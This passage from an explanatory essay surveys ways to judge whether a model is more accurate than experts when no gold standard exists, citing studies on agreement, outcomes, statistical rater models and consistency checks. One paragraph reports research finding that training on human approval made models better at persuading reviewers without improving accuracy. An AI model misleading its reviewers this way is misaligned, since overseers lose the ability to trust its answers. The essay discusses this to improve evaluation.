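For *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) had 83 people label more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. They expected the annotators' agreement to be an approximate upper limit on their models' performance. The Polish and English results fit this expectation. On Polish tweets, the model stopped improving at about 150,000 examples, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, just below the annotators' 0.57. On English tweets, it was still improving at 0.52,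 compared with 0.61 for the annotators. But the Bulgarian model slightly exceeded its annotators' agreement, with 0.38 against 0.37, and the German model also exceeded its annotators' agreement. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that agreement below 0.4 is a poor guide to how difficult a task is.

So low agreement often predicts a low score, but it isn't a strict limit. On any one case, however, a model can't agree with a randomly chosen expert more often than the share of experts who hold the most popular view, which is 60% for our panel of ten. This limits only agreement, and a model could be right about every mole while agreeing with few of the experts. The most careful of the statements that Boguslav and Cohen collected describes agreement as the upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", which is closer to the truth.

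Researchers who believe in a ceiling can also accept a limit that comes from their own methods. By 2020, models that sorted recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal had reached 89.8% accuracy on a standard data set. Some researchers suggested that about 90% was the maximum, because human experts agree about 90% of the time in routine practice. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, then reached 99.0% on the same data.

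The earlier models cut each recording into short pieces and labeled every piece of an abnormal recording "abnormal", even if it looked normal. They then typically averaged their predictions for the pieces, so they could miss a brief abnormality. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second model to combine the predictions. On a larger and more varied set of recordings, they reached 86.7%, which they describe as close to the assumed ceiling for data of that kind. There is little reason to trust this ceiling, since the first one did not hold.

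The 99.0% still measures agreement. The test set had 276 recordings, so the model differed from the labels on about three of them. If the labelers had misread ten recordings, the model must have repeated about seven or more of their mistakes.

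## How superhuman accuracy can be shown without a gold standard

A model has superhuman accuracy if it is right more often than the best available experts. The best evidence of this is usually what later happens to the patient. Scoring the model against the experts' majority vote can't show it, because that measure treats the majority as always right. Checking whether the model contradicts itself can't show it either, since a model can be consistently wrong.

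### Later outcomes

Breast screening offers a way to check accuracy without relying on radiologists' judgment. Women in Sweden usually have a mammogram every one and a half to two years, and doctors call a cancer that turns up between two screenings an interval cancer. If a new way of reading mammograms misses fewer cancers, fewer interval cancers should appear.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used this check in a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

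| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers, a statistically significant difference. Interval cancers were 12% less common in their group, but this could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it did. As Gommers and colleagues told Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the trial was not powered to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

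The two results are less independent than they look. The rates, combined with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The shares in the table then imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So screening found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Unless chance explains the gap, most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, or perhaps never. Finding either kind raises the share found at screening, although finding the first kind early may save lives and finding the second only leads to needless treatment.

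It is somewhat reassuring that the gain was in invasive cancers, on which pathologists nearly always agree, rather than in cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Interval cancers are also an imperfect check. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) notes that they include new, aggressive tumors as well as missed ones, and no reader could have found a tumor that did not exist yet.

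The trial also tested radiologists using AI, so it doesn't show how the AI would do alone, and it compared them with ordinary double reading, not with the best radiologists in the country. It therefore isn't evidence that a model has superhuman accuracy, but it is good evidence that radiologists using AI do at least as well as the usual practice, and probably better, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

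Outcomes are harder to use for the mole because they can reveal a missed melanoma but not a false alarm. If a mole is called benign and melanoma later spreads from it, the diagnosis was wrong. But if a mole is called melanoma and a surgeon removes more skin, a patient who stays well may have been cured or may never have had cancer.

A randomized trial could avoid this problem. A hospital could randomly assign patients to pathologists working with or without the model, then count deaths and operations in each group, without learning the right answer for any one mole. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% in the share of patients whose cancer spreads, the trial would need almost 11,000 patients in each group and years of follow-up.

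### Old cases with known diagnoses

Researchers can avoid the wait by testing a model on past cases that doctors eventually solved. Microsoft did this for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. The test comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned each of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a series of decisions. The physician or AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to make a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the findings.

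MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

A few bad labels can't explain gaps this large. But The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) and EconoTimes report that the physicians were generalists working alone, and in a real hospital puzzling cases like these would go to specialists. The journal had also published the cases, so the underlying models may have seen some of them in training. The result shows that the system is much better than a generalist at solving simulated cases, but not whether it is better than the best specialists.

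More seriously, the test contains only cases that somebody solved. When experts stay divided, there is no final diagnosis to compare the model's answer with. To judge the model on those cases, we have to assume that if it does well on solved cases, it will also do well on unsolved ones.

That assumption is easier to accept if the solved cases were once as doubtful as the unsolved ones. Researchers could collect slides that split pathologists six to four until a later test settled the matter, then check whether the model had been right more often than the pathologists, given the same early evidence. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an emergency-room study that comes close to this. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model real past cases and graded its diagnoses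 at three points from the patient's arrival to admission. On arrival, the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). A case that is puzzling on arrival may be easy to diagnose a day later, so such cases do test judgment under doubt, but not under doubt that never clears up.

Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That comparison would again measure only agreement, unless the researchers also follow the patients to see which assessments were right.

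### Training on the outcome

Developers can also train a model on an outcome instead of experts' verdicts. Radiologists grade X-rays of arthritic knees for severity, but Black patients often report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict from the X-rays how much pain patients reported, without using the radiologists' grades.

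The grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%, so the X-rays must have contained information related to pain that the standard grade leaves out. A model trained to imitate the grades would have learned to leave out that information too, and would have scored better when judged against radiologists' grades.

The model did better than radiologists at predicting pain, which doesn't make it better at grading arthritis. The grade was never meant to measure pain, and pain depends on many things besides the state of the joint. But predicting pain arguably matters more to someone deciding whether to have surgery. Choosing an outcome to predict is also a judgment about what matters, and a model trained on a badly chosen outcome will be accurate about the wrong thing.

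### Accuracy from patterns of agreement

If no outcome is available, statisticians can sometimes estimate how accurate raters are from how often they agree. This is impossible with only two raters and one group of patients. Suppose a model and a pathologist read many slides, half of which show melanoma, and agree on 68% of them. They could each be right 80% of the time, since both would then be right on 64% of slides and both wrong on 4%. But they would also agree on 68% if the model were right 95% of the time and the pathologist 70%, or the reverse.

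When a model and a pathologist each judge whether the same slides show melanoma, each has two error rates, one for melanomas and one for benign moles. The share of slides that show melanoma is also unknown, which makes five unknowns. The data give the frequencies of four results: both say yes, both say no, only the model says yes, or only the pathologist does. These add up to 100%, so only three of them are free to vary, and three observed numbers can't determine five unknowns.

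Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found a solution in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). If the same two readers also read slides from a second population with a different rate of melanoma, this adds three frequencies but only one unknown, the second population's rate, which brings the totals to six frequencies and six unknowns.

Suppose that only 10% of the slides at a second hospital show melanoma. Each possible explanation of the 68% agreement now predicts something different. (For simplicity, the table assumes that each reader is equally accurate on melanomas and benign moles, which Hui and Walter's method doesn't require.)

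| Explanation | Slides the model calls melanoma | Slides the pathologist calls melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right 80% of the time | 26% | 26% |
| Model 95%, pathologist 70% | 14% | 34% |
| Model 70%, pathologist 95% | 34% | 14% |

All three explanations are consistent with both readers calling half of the slides melanoma at the first hospital. The disease is rarer at the second hospital, and the more accurate reader's share of melanoma calls falls further there, so comparing the two readers' drops shows which one is more accurate.

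The method assumes each reader's error rates are the same at both hospitals. They may differ if one hospital is a specialist center that gets the hardest moles. The equations also have a second solution, in which both readers are worse than chance and every label is reversed, so someone has to rule that out on other grounds.

With three or more readers, one population can be enough. Three yes-or-no readers produce eight possible patterns of votes, of which seven frequencies can vary, and there are seven unknowns. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published a general method for groups of readers in 1979, which they applied to anesthetists who judged whether patients were fit for surgery. The method works in a loop:

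1. Guess the right answer for each case, for example from the majority vote.
2. Estimate each reader's error rates by comparing their verdicts with these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the readers who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If a reader is right a fraction p of the time, their yes-or-no vote gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). One reader who is right 95% of the time outweighs three who are right 70% of the time, but not four. If the six pathologists who called our mole melanoma were right only 60% of the time, and the four who called it benign were right 90% of the time, the odds would be 576 to 1 in favor of benign, assuming both diagnoses were equally likely at the start.

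In a simple case, we can see how this could reveal a superhuman model. If readers i and j are equally accurate on both kinds of slide and make unrelated errors, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Suppose two pathologists agree with each other on 68% of slides, while the model agrees with each of them on 77%. Putting these three agreement rates into the equation gives an accuracy of 80% for each pathologist and 95% for the model. The model's higher agreement proves little by itself, since a model that merely predicts the most popular answer among pathologists would have it too. It is evidence of accuracy only if we assume that the errors of the model and the two pathologists are unrelated.

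### When raters share errors

That assumption often fails. Suppose pathologist A is right 70% of the time, and the model, trained on A's labels, gives the same verdict as A on 95% of slides. The model is then right about 68% of the time. Pathologist B, who trained elsewhere, is right 90% of the time.

| Reader | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist A | 70% | 100% |
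| Model | 68% | 95% |
| Pathologist B | 90% | 66% |

The estimates rank B, the best reader, last. A and the model agree so often that the calculation treats their shared answer as the truth, so B's disagreements with it count as errors. More data doesn't help, because the agreement rates are already exact.

Shared errors can also come from the slide. If a fifth of the slides would mislead any reader because the laboratory's slice missed the malignant part, the calculation measures how well each reader recognizes what a slide looks like. A model with an estimated accuracy of 95% would actually be right only 77% of the time. The readers' ranking would stay the same, since the bad slides mislead them all equally.

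Statisticians have extended these methods to allow for related errors, but each relationship adds an unknown. Researchers then need more raters or populations, or they must assume which raters share errors, and the votes alone may not show whether that assumption is correct.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method on nine small language models. They had each model answer 1,560 questions eight times each, and used the known correct answers only to check the method's results.

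| How the nine models' answers are combined | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| All eight attempts, equal weights | 71.4% |
| All eight attempts, weights from known answers | 76.2% |
| All eight attempts, weights from agreement alone | 76.9% |

The weights estimated from agreement worked about as well as weights based on known answers, and the small difference could be chance. On questions where at least one model gave the right answer but it was not the most popular one, the majority vote got 6.2% right and the method got 55.5%. So agreement patterns can sometimes show that a minority is right, which counting votes on a single case cannot do.

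The method was much worse at estimating its own reliability: its average confidence was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of its answers were right. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent. This was equally true of models from the same family and models from different families, so choosing AI systems from different companies may not make their errors independent.

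Rozza and colleagues tried two related methods that ranked the nine models in almost exactly the right order but overestimated the accuracy of all of them, by an average of 14 points with one method and 10 with the other. This is encouraging, because a claim of superhuman accuracy depends on the order. But all nine raters were language models. In a mixed group of models and pathologists, the models might share errors mainly with one another, and the calculation could then favor them as it favored pathologist A.

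The calculation can also settle on a wrong solution. When Rozza and colleagues used only one answer per model, another solution fit the data better than the one they reported. It rated the strongest models as the least reliable and was right about 9% of the time. Their calculation avoided it only because of the starting values they used.

### What disagreement rules out

Logic gives weaker conclusions but doesn't require the raters' errors to be independent. If two pathologists disagree about a slide, at least one of them is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this idea into a method for ruling out combinations of the raters' accuracies using only their answers.

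In one example, GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model) and a panel of people both compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers.

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

GPT-4 declared only three ties, so if eight of the pairs really were ties, it recognized at most three of them. The right answers could be divided among the three kinds of pair in 351 ways. By checking them all, we can find the highest accuracy that both judges could have reached on all three kinds at once. If someone requires higher accuracy than that, we can conclude, without knowing the right answer for any pair, that at least one judge failed.

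Corrada-Emmanuel puts this limit at about 46%, which appears to be a mistake. If the right answers were 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, both judges could have been right on at least two thirds of each kind. They could not both have exceeded two thirds on every kind, because then there could be at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties, which account for only 23 of the 25 pairs. The method is sound, but in this example it rules out less than Corrada-Emmanuel suggests.

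Comparing verdicts case by case can give a tighter limit. When two people disagree on a share d of cases, their average accuracy can't be higher than 1 − d/2. In the American skin study, two pathologists reading the same slide chose the same one of five classes only 55% of the time. The pathologists' average accuracy therefore can't have been higher than 77.5%, whatever the right answers were.

Corrada-Emmanuel recommends that researchers who build labels from divided experts always report a limit of this kind, which would be more informative than an agreement rate. Two experts who agree 80% of the time have an average error rate of at least 10%, though many people would find that level of agreement acceptable.

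These are only upper limits on accuracy. They can't show that a model is right, because raters who all agree could all be mistaken. If some other method showed that a model was right on 85% of the skin slides, the limit of 77.5% would prove that it beat the average pathologist, even though nobody had measured the pathologists' accuracy. It would not prove that the model beat the best pathologist, who might have been right every time.

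The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer. When two people disagree because a category is vague, perhaps neither is wrong.

### Specialists who can only exclude answers

Sometimes no expert can solve a case, but many can rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

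Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says no, that answer is excluded, and the researchers check whether the model had chosen it. A model that is right never chooses an excluded answer. A model that is wrong does so with a probability of 1 / (K − 1), because the excluded answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is how often the model avoids the excluded answer, then

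accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If each question has four possible answers, a model that avoids the excluded one 95% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%, which we can calculate without anyone knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy times as many exclusions to get the same precision, where K is the number of possible answers. That factor is about 3.4 in this example, but it rises to 71 with 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20% of the time.

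When Yin and colleagues tested this on summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease, exclusions gave an accuracy estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from the right answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions gave 10.8% and the right answers gave 19.4%, but the exclusion estimate had a standard error of about 16 points, which makes it nearly useless. Combining exclusions with right answers gave the most stable estimates.

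However, Yin and colleagues did not use real specialists. They generated the exclusions from the known answers, so every exclusion was correct. Real specialists would sometimes exclude the right answer, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. If 2% of the exclusions in the four-answer example were wrong, a model that is 85% accurate would appear to be about 80% accurate. Specialists' fields can also overlap, and they would then disagree about which field a case belonged to.

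The same procedure could estimate the accuracy of human experts by treating their answers like the model's, so the two could be compared directly. It is most useful for questions that cross several fields, where no one person knows enough. It doesn't help in the case of the ten pathologists, because they all already work in the relevant field, and when the only choices are melanoma and benign, excluding one is the same as choosing the other.

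### Blind review of disputed cases

Researchers can also compare the model with an expert only on cases where they disagree. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the disputed cases. Researchers can ask independent reviewers which answer is right, without revealing which came from the model.

Suppose the model and a pathologist disagree on 200 of 1,000 slides, and the reviewers side with the model on 120 of the 200. If the reviewers are always right, the model is correct on 40 more slides than the pathologist, a lead of 4 percentage points. Reviewing only the disagreements takes much less work than reviewing all 1,000 slides, so the reviewers can spend more time on each one or order extra stains. They shouldn't be told which answer came from the model, because a reviewer who distrusts AI, or trusts it too much,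 would otherwise judge the answer by its source.

If reviewers make random mistakes, their votes will understate the model's lead. For example, if they pick the right answer 70% of the time, regardless of who gave it, and the model gets 60% of their votes, then the model was right in 75% of the disputes.

The more serious problem is that reviewers may favor the answer with the more persuasive explanation. Suppose the model is right in exactly half of the 200 disputes, so it is no better than the pathologist. Its explanations are fluent and thorough, while the pathologist writes two hurried lines. The reviewers choose the model's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. They therefore side with the model in 65% of disputes, and the model appears to lead by 6 points.

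Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made it better at convincing people its answers were right, but did not make those answers more accurate. A developer who then used human reviewers to show that the model was superhuman would be relying on the same judgment the model had learned to sway.

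Researchers can reduce the bias by showing reviewers only the two verdicts, or by having someone rewrite both explanations in the same style. But reviewers sometimes cannot see that an unusual answer is right without a good explanation. A better safeguard is to mix in disputes with known answers and measure how often reviewers choose the model's answer when it is wrong. This shows how easily the model can mislead them, at least on such disputes.

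Reviewers may also be biased against the model. If they trained under the same teacher as the pathologist, they will tend to share the pathologist's mistakes and reject the model's correct answers. For the mole, the reviewers would be more pathologists looking at the same slide, so they probably wouldn't settle the matter.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Experts can also provide useful evidence by predicting one another's answers. Economists use the term "peer prediction" for schemes that score people's answers against other people's and aim to reward honesty even when nobody can check the truth. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a related rule, in which everyone gives their own answer and guesses how many others will agree. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

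Suppose the six pathologists who call the mole melanoma expect 90% of their colleagues to say the same, while the four who call it benign expect 65% to say melanoma. The average prediction is 80% melanoma and 20% benign. 40% say benign, twice the predicted share, so the rule picks "benign" even though the majority said melanoma. The reasoning is that the four may know about a harmless growth that closely resembles melanoma. They would then expect most colleagues to mistake it for melanoma, while colleagues who had never heard of it would expect almost everyone to agree.

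The same numbers could arise if the four hold an eccentric theory and know it is unpopular. The rule works when people's predictions reflect what they know about the evidence. We can't tell whether they do from the votes and predictions for one slide.

Recent evidence for the rule is modest. Rozza and colleagues tested a version that predicts each answer's popularity from how the models' answers usually correlate, so no model has to guess what the others will say. This version was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the majority vote and 72.3% for the researchers' own method using the same single answers. It also did worse than the best model alone. The rule may be a useful check on a majority label, but it is weak evidence that a model is superhuman.

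### When the split is about values

None of these methods applies when experts disagree about values. The two pathologists described earlier agree that a mole has a 15% chance of spreading but give it different names because they fear different mistakes. The outcome can't show that either is wrong, since both gave the mole a 15% chance of spreading. A statistical analysis of their votes would still produce an accuracy for each, but only because it assumes that one of the two names is correct.

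"Superhuman accuracy" means nothing here until someone chooses a target. If the target is the chance of spread, a model could estimate it better than both pathologists. If it is the decision that does the least harm, someone has to judge how much worse a missed melanoma is than a needless operation, and that judgment can change which reader is better.

Suppose that on the same set of slides, a model misses 2 melanomas and causes 30 needless operations, while a pathologist misses 5 and causes 10. If a missed melanoma is as bad as five needless operations, the model's errors add up to 40 and the pathologist's to 35, so the pathologist is better. If it is as bad as ten, the totals are 50 and 60, and the model is better. The totals are equal when a missed melanoma is as bad as about 6.7 needless operations. A developer who claims that the model outperforms the pathologist is therefore claiming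 that a missed melanoma should count for more than that, and patients who weigh the two errors differently have good reason to disagree about the claim.

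## How consistent models and experts are

Nobody can find out what the mole would have become, but anyone can check whether a model contradicts itself about it. Self-consistency, a model's agreement with itself, involves three separate demands:

- The model should give the same answer when someone asks the same question again in the same words.
- It should give the same answer when someone rewords the question, or turns the slide upside down.
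- Its answers to related questions should fit together logically. If it gives melanoma a 60% chance, it should give "not melanoma" a 40% chance.

A model that answers "60%" to every question passes the first two tests perfectly but fails the third, because it gives a 60% chance both that a lesion is melanoma and that it isn't.

### Proving a mistake without knowing the answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models that may be better than any human by looking for contradictions in their answers. It uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it doesn't, at least one of the two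 numbers is wrong, although the test can't show which.

The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If two answers should be equal but differ by 0.1, at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more.

The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In other tests, they played the engine's recommended move or the only legal move, or swapped the two sides' positions.

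| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The engine ran in a deterministic mode, which should give the same board the same rating. It did, but it did not always give a rotated board the same rating as the original, even though the two are the same case in different forms.

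The 6.1% comes from a harsh test, which used randomly generated positions and recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board. The engine was more consistent on the other three tests, which used positions from a database of real games, but some of its contradictions were serious. In one master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% once Black had played it. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

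The engine would still beat any human, so proving that a model contradicts itself doesn't show that it is worse than the experts. A model could be more accurate than every pathologist and still change its diagnosis of a few moles when someone rotated the slide.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models that are now obsolete. When they reworded forecasting questions, GPT-4's probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points on 12.5% of them. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced the rate of large inconsistencies on pairs of opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but increased it on reworded questions from 12.5% to 17.3%.

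### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A follow-up by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared models' consistency on ten logical rules with their accuracy on questions that had since been settled. One set of questions came from forecasting websites and the other from news articles. The table gives the correlations between consistency and accuracy.

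| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first rule predicted accuracy well, while the second was unreliable. One reason may be that a model can easily satisfy the second without knowing anything. A model that answers "50%" to every question passes the second rule but fails the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

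These correlations come from a small group of models, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they fit together better. This made the system more consistent on the rules it enforced, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or the accuracy of its forecasts.

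*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested the consistency of 15 models' probabilities, including those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar asked each model 14 questions about a stock's next daily return, one per session, then calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at the model's odds.

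In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two together, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A gambler who bet on each of the separate ranges and against the combined one would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

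GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Even so, its answers allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of 100 combinations of stock and day, which is too much for rounding to explain. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the model less consistent, while putting all 14 questions in one request made it almost perfectly consistent. A surgeon who wants several related probabilities may therefore do better to ask for them together.

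The logical demand also covers evidence that nobody has yet seen. Suppose a model gives a 58% chance that an extra stain of the mole will come back positive, and puts the probability of melanoma at 93% if it does and 14% if it doesn't. The probability of melanoma before the test must then be

0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 ≈ 60%

If the model gives 45%, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this check to seven recent models, mostly with invented evidence such as news sources' track records or a machine's inspection log. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their other numbers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

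Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate instability from contradictions that persist however the question is worded. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average gaps, roughly 6 points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording and so largely canceled out, while Gemini's tended to persist in every wording. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 57 test items, but they show that two models with the same inconsistency score can have different problems.

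In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. This is partly inevitable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the right one. A large gap is therefore a useful warning even for the mole, where we don't know the right answer, but it doesn't show which number to trust. On the most inconsistent answers, the implied probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Even answers with small gaps were wrong by a moderate amount on average.

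### The same question again

Some of the clearest evidence about asking a model the same question repeatedly comes from law. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They put each case to three leading models of the time, 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature to 0 so that the software would always pick the highest-scoring word.

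| Model | Cases on which it changed sides at least once | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A model counted as changing sides if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. A model that departed from its usual answer 5% of the time would do so at least once in 64% of sets of 20, so these rates don't mean that half of Gemini's answers were random. Claude was much more consistent than GPT-4o but no more likely to agree with the court.

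A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The two answers in each pair gave the arguments different weight, as the judges may have done when they split. But different models mostly changed sides on different cases. All three changed sides on only 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected by chance, so one model changing sides was weak evidence that a case was especially hard. Every case had divided the judges, so the study can't show whether models are more consistent when judges agree.

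*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as AI judges. On each of 29 tasks, each model compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, a judge gave its most common verdict 86% of the time, and the two judges' most common verdicts matched on 76% of the tasks.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. If a judge gives its usual verdict on one task 86% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, two of its runs will agree only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some changes in verdict may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. The answers were close in quality, which made the task harder than usual. Rewording the instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

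A model can score answers consistently and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so the answers were not especially disputed. LLaMA's scores averaged about 23 points higher than the raters'.

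The consistency of newer models depends heavily on the task. Leading models gave the same recommendation ten times out of ten on most of the clinical dilemmas described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost as consistent when they predicted how people would answer a survey. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.97 over ten runs for both models, but 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on another for GPT-5.4-mini.

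Harder problems produce more variation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs. GPT-6-Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time, so a single run could be misleading about what it can do.

Answers can vary most on open-ended tasks. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models repeatedly name the main themes in the same customer comments. On a measure where 0 means the same themes every time, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.71. So a model that always gives the same diagnosis may still give different reasons for it.

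Rewording a question doesn't always make a model's answers vary more. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of questions about bird flu, GPT-5's answers to reworded questions were slightly more alike in meaning than its answers to identical questions. Gemini's were about equally alike in both cases.

None of these studies shows whether models are more consistent than experts. In the American skin study, pathologists put a slide in the same class again 67% of the time, but the AI judges' 86% is a different measure. The pathologists also chose among five classes and waited at least eight months, while the judges mostly chose between two answers in a single experiment. The human agreement rates that Yagubyan lists are for different people judging the same case. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that the standard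 collections of human ratings for such tasks contain no repeat ratings by the same person. For a fair comparison, researchers could give a model the skin study's slides twice and sort its diagnoses into the same five classes.

### Why identical requests get different answers

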